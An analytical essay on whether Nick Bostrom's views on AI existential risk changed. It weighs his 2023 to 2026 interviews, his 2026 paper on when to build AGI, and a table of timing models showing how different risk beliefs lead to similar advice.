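Bostrom was more direct with Raskin, in an interview that was online by June 2026. Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that the subject of his career had become so prominent. Bostrom said it was sad that the risks he had written about still looked plausible, because the world would be safer if he had been wrong. He said that as AI advanced, there did "really seem to be these big difficulties with alignment", which he called "an unfortunate vindication". He would probably not have said this if he had come to think AI was much safer.

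Even so, Bostrom's P(doom) could have fallen while alignment came to look harder, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive. Suppose he raised his estimate of the chance of misalignment from 40 to 60 per cent, but lowered his estimate of the chance that a misaligned system would kill everyone from 90 to 40 per cent. His P(doom) would fall from 36 to 24 per cent, and he could still truthfully say that alignment looked harder than before. He hasn't indicated that he made such a revision, but his remarks to Raskin are compatible with one.

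Shortform's *#2525* (2026) summarises Bostrom's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, which it dates to 14 July. According to the summary, Bostrom thought superintelligence might be only a few years away. He said a brief, deliberate slowdown just before it arrived could vastly improve safety, but doubted that commercial and national rivalry would allow one. If he thought a short slowdown could help that much, he presumably thought the danger was considerable.

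The summary wrongly puts the number of people who die each year "from preventable causes" at over 65 million, which is close to the number who die from all causes. The error matters for his argument because most of these deaths are preventable only if superintelligence can cure ageing and nearly all disease, which is the benefit he hopes for.

His doubts about a slowdown continue an old worry that nobody is in control. In a 2014 interview, the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he compared humanity to a school bus speeding down a mountain road, full of quarrelling children, with nobody in the driver's seat. He said that humanity had never been in control of its destiny. In July 2026 he was still describing a race that nobody could easily slow. He would have had a good reason to lower his P(doom) if he had come to believe that governments were steering AI competently,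 but this description suggests that he had not.

In a November 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Bostrom said that *Deep Utopia* reflected no change in his underlying views. He supported keeping the ability to pause AI development and coordinating a slowdown if safety work fell behind. He thought a permanent halt was far-fetched but could be catastrophic. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen opposes slowing AI down, so Bostrom was not just trying to please his hosts.

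By then he had been denying any basic change for more than three years, first to The New York Times in April 2023 and then to Ough in 2024. These denials deserve some caution, because someone who issued a famous warning has a reason to present himself as having been right all along, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

But if Bostrom believed the risk had fallen, he also had a reason to say so. In his models, a lower initial risk either favours an earlier launch or makes no difference, so a lower estimate would have strengthened his case for speed. Yet while making that case, he told interviewers that AI was quite risky and that alignment looked difficult. A large, undisclosed fall in his estimate is therefore unlikely.

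### Bans, warnings and the danger of waiting

When public fear of AI grew, Bostrom began saying that a permanent ban had become more likely. He said this to Read in 2023 and to Knight in 2024.

A person can raise their estimate of the chance of a ban without thinking AI any safer, as Mowshowitz did. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard* he strongly agreed that overshoot looked "a lot more possible now than months ago", although he feared AI far more than a ban. He put the chance that humanity never builds AGI at more than 1 per cent, but below 10 per cent if AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives for at least a few decades. Bostrom gave no figure, but his 2023 remarks fit the same range.

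The growing chance of a ban explains these warnings well, but it explains the 2026 paper less well. The paper lists a permanent ban among the dangers of a pause, but none of the formulas in Bostrom's timing models includes a chance that a pause becomes permanent. His worry also does not seem to have grown much since 2024. In November 2026, he described a permanent halt as far-fetched, despite that year's campaigns for restraint.

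Bostrom already believed by about 2016 that further warnings would add less. He told Fitch at the time that *Superintelligence* had succeeded in drawing attention to the risk, and he gave much the same explanation to Read in 2023 and to Knight in 2024.

In 2026 he told Raskin that people may have only "a brief window of opportunity" to contribute to an issue between when it emerges and when it is settled. A philosopher who thinks this way will look for questions that few others have reached. This best explains *Deep Utopia*, which he began around 2018, years before he started to worry about overshoot. It also partly explains the 2026 paper, since earlier work on the timing of AI had mostly taken the impersonal view. But he could have chosen many other neglected questions, so this does not explain why he chose the one whose answer favours speed.

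Bostrom's belief that civilisation cannot safely wait is even older. According to Shortform, he listed nuclear war, synthetic biology, bioterrorism and supervolcanoes among the other dangers when he spoke to Rogan. Mowshowitz suspected in 2023 that Bostrom disagreed with Bensinger partly because of this belief, since Bostrom seemed to think humanity was more "on the clock".

The belief may be right, but Bostrom has held it since at least 2002, so it cannot by itself explain a change in what he says. Supervolcanoes, for example, are no more likely to erupt than they were when he wrote *Superintelligence*. The belief could explain the change only if he had also concluded that waiting had become much more dangerous. But in his 2024 paper on the cosmic host, he worried less about extinction during a delay than about permanent stagnation. His urgency therefore comes from the possibility that humanity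 never builds superintelligence.

### People now alive

Greater concern for people now alive would most directly explain the 2026 paper, because its models include only them. Bostrom has said that he does not regard concern for existing people alone as a complete moral position. When Levy objected that extinction would also prevent future births, Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with that" but that the paper addressed a different question.

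He also told Levy that he was "irked" by people who say that anyone who builds AI is "going to kill me and my children". That complaint is about people now alive, so Bostrom could answer it by comparing their life expectancy with and without AI. Doing so would not commit him to the view that only existing people matter. On this account, he wrote the paper to answer an argument that had become common, and his own moral beliefs need not have changed.

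But he has used the same argument several times, including in a 2025 reply to a critic on LessWrong. In 2026 he asked Levy to consider what would be best for "you and me and our families and the people in Bangladesh", and the number of people who die each year came up again in his conversation with Rogan. He also made this case in 2003 and 2014, but both times he included a separate conclusion for those who give moral weight to future people. He planned to do the same in 2026 but did not finish.

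Bostrom's emphasis has plainly changed. It is much harder to tell whether he now gives future people less weight when deciding what he wants to happen. If he published the matching analysis and it recommended decades of preparation, readers could see which of the two recommendations he preferred.

### "Not any time soon"

The best evidence that Bostrom changed more than his emphasis comes from an older question-and-answer session, which Mowshowitz mentions in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* without giving a date. Asked whether humanity should build AI, Bostrom answered "not any time soon". According to Mowshowitz, he also endorsed building it once people knew how to do so safely. In 2026, however, he advised developers to reach AGI quickly and save most of their caution for the period just before full deployment.

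The change in Bostrom's recommendations doesn't show that he lowered his P(doom). His advice had already changed from speed to delay between 2003 and 2014, though he thought the technology dangerous throughout. When he recommended speed in 2003, he also warned that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" and that its makers had to give it "human-friendly motivations".

His timing model and Binder's earlier one show how people with very different estimates of the risk can give the same advice. The table assumes that safety research removes 10 per cent of AI's risk each year. The second-to-last column gives the yearly chance that humanity loses its future while it waits, through a permanent ban or another catastrophe.

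| Main belief | Whose interests count | Risk of launching AI today | Yearly danger of waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous and waiting is fairly safe | Everyone who might ever live | 20% | 0.1% | 29 years |
| AI is fairly safe | Everyone who might ever live | 1% | 0.1% | 8 months |
| Waiting may cost humanity its future | Everyone who might ever live | 20% | 2.4% | 8 months |
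| Delay costs too many lives | People now alive | 20% | Not counted | 8 months |

Someone with the beliefs in the top row could reasonably say "not any time soon", while someone with any of the other three sets of beliefs would recommend launching within a year. Only one of those three sets includes a lower risk from AI than the top row. We could not tell from their advice alone whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 20.

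Bostrom's estimate of the risk would have had to fall a long way to explain the new advice by itself. In the top row of the same figures, halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent shortens the wait only from 29 years to about 22. To shorten it to eight months, the risk would have to fall to about 1 per cent, which is very hard to reconcile with his calling AI "quite risky" in May 2026. A smaller fall is possible but would explain little of the change.

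Bostrom's beliefs about safety research could explain more. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, the 29-year wait would shrink to about seven years, even with today's risk unchanged. Bostrom expects research to speed up once developers have a real AGI to study. He could have become more hopeful about what researchers can achieve in a short time without coming to see an immediate launch as less dangerous.

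Oliver Habryka, who criticised the 2026 paper on LessWrong, believes that Bostrom favours acceleration more than he says. Some evidence fits this view. Bostrom published the half of his analysis that supports speed, expected people to quote it loosely, and told Levy that the arguments of "doomers" had irked him. But he also defended the ability to pause in an interview with a firm whose co-founder wants faster AI development, where he had little reason to hide any enthusiasm for acceleration.

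Bostrom's public statements cannot establish what he privately prefers. But Habryka's suspicion is about how fast Bostrom wants AI to arrive. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today can want AI soon while believing it has a one-in-five chance of killing them all.
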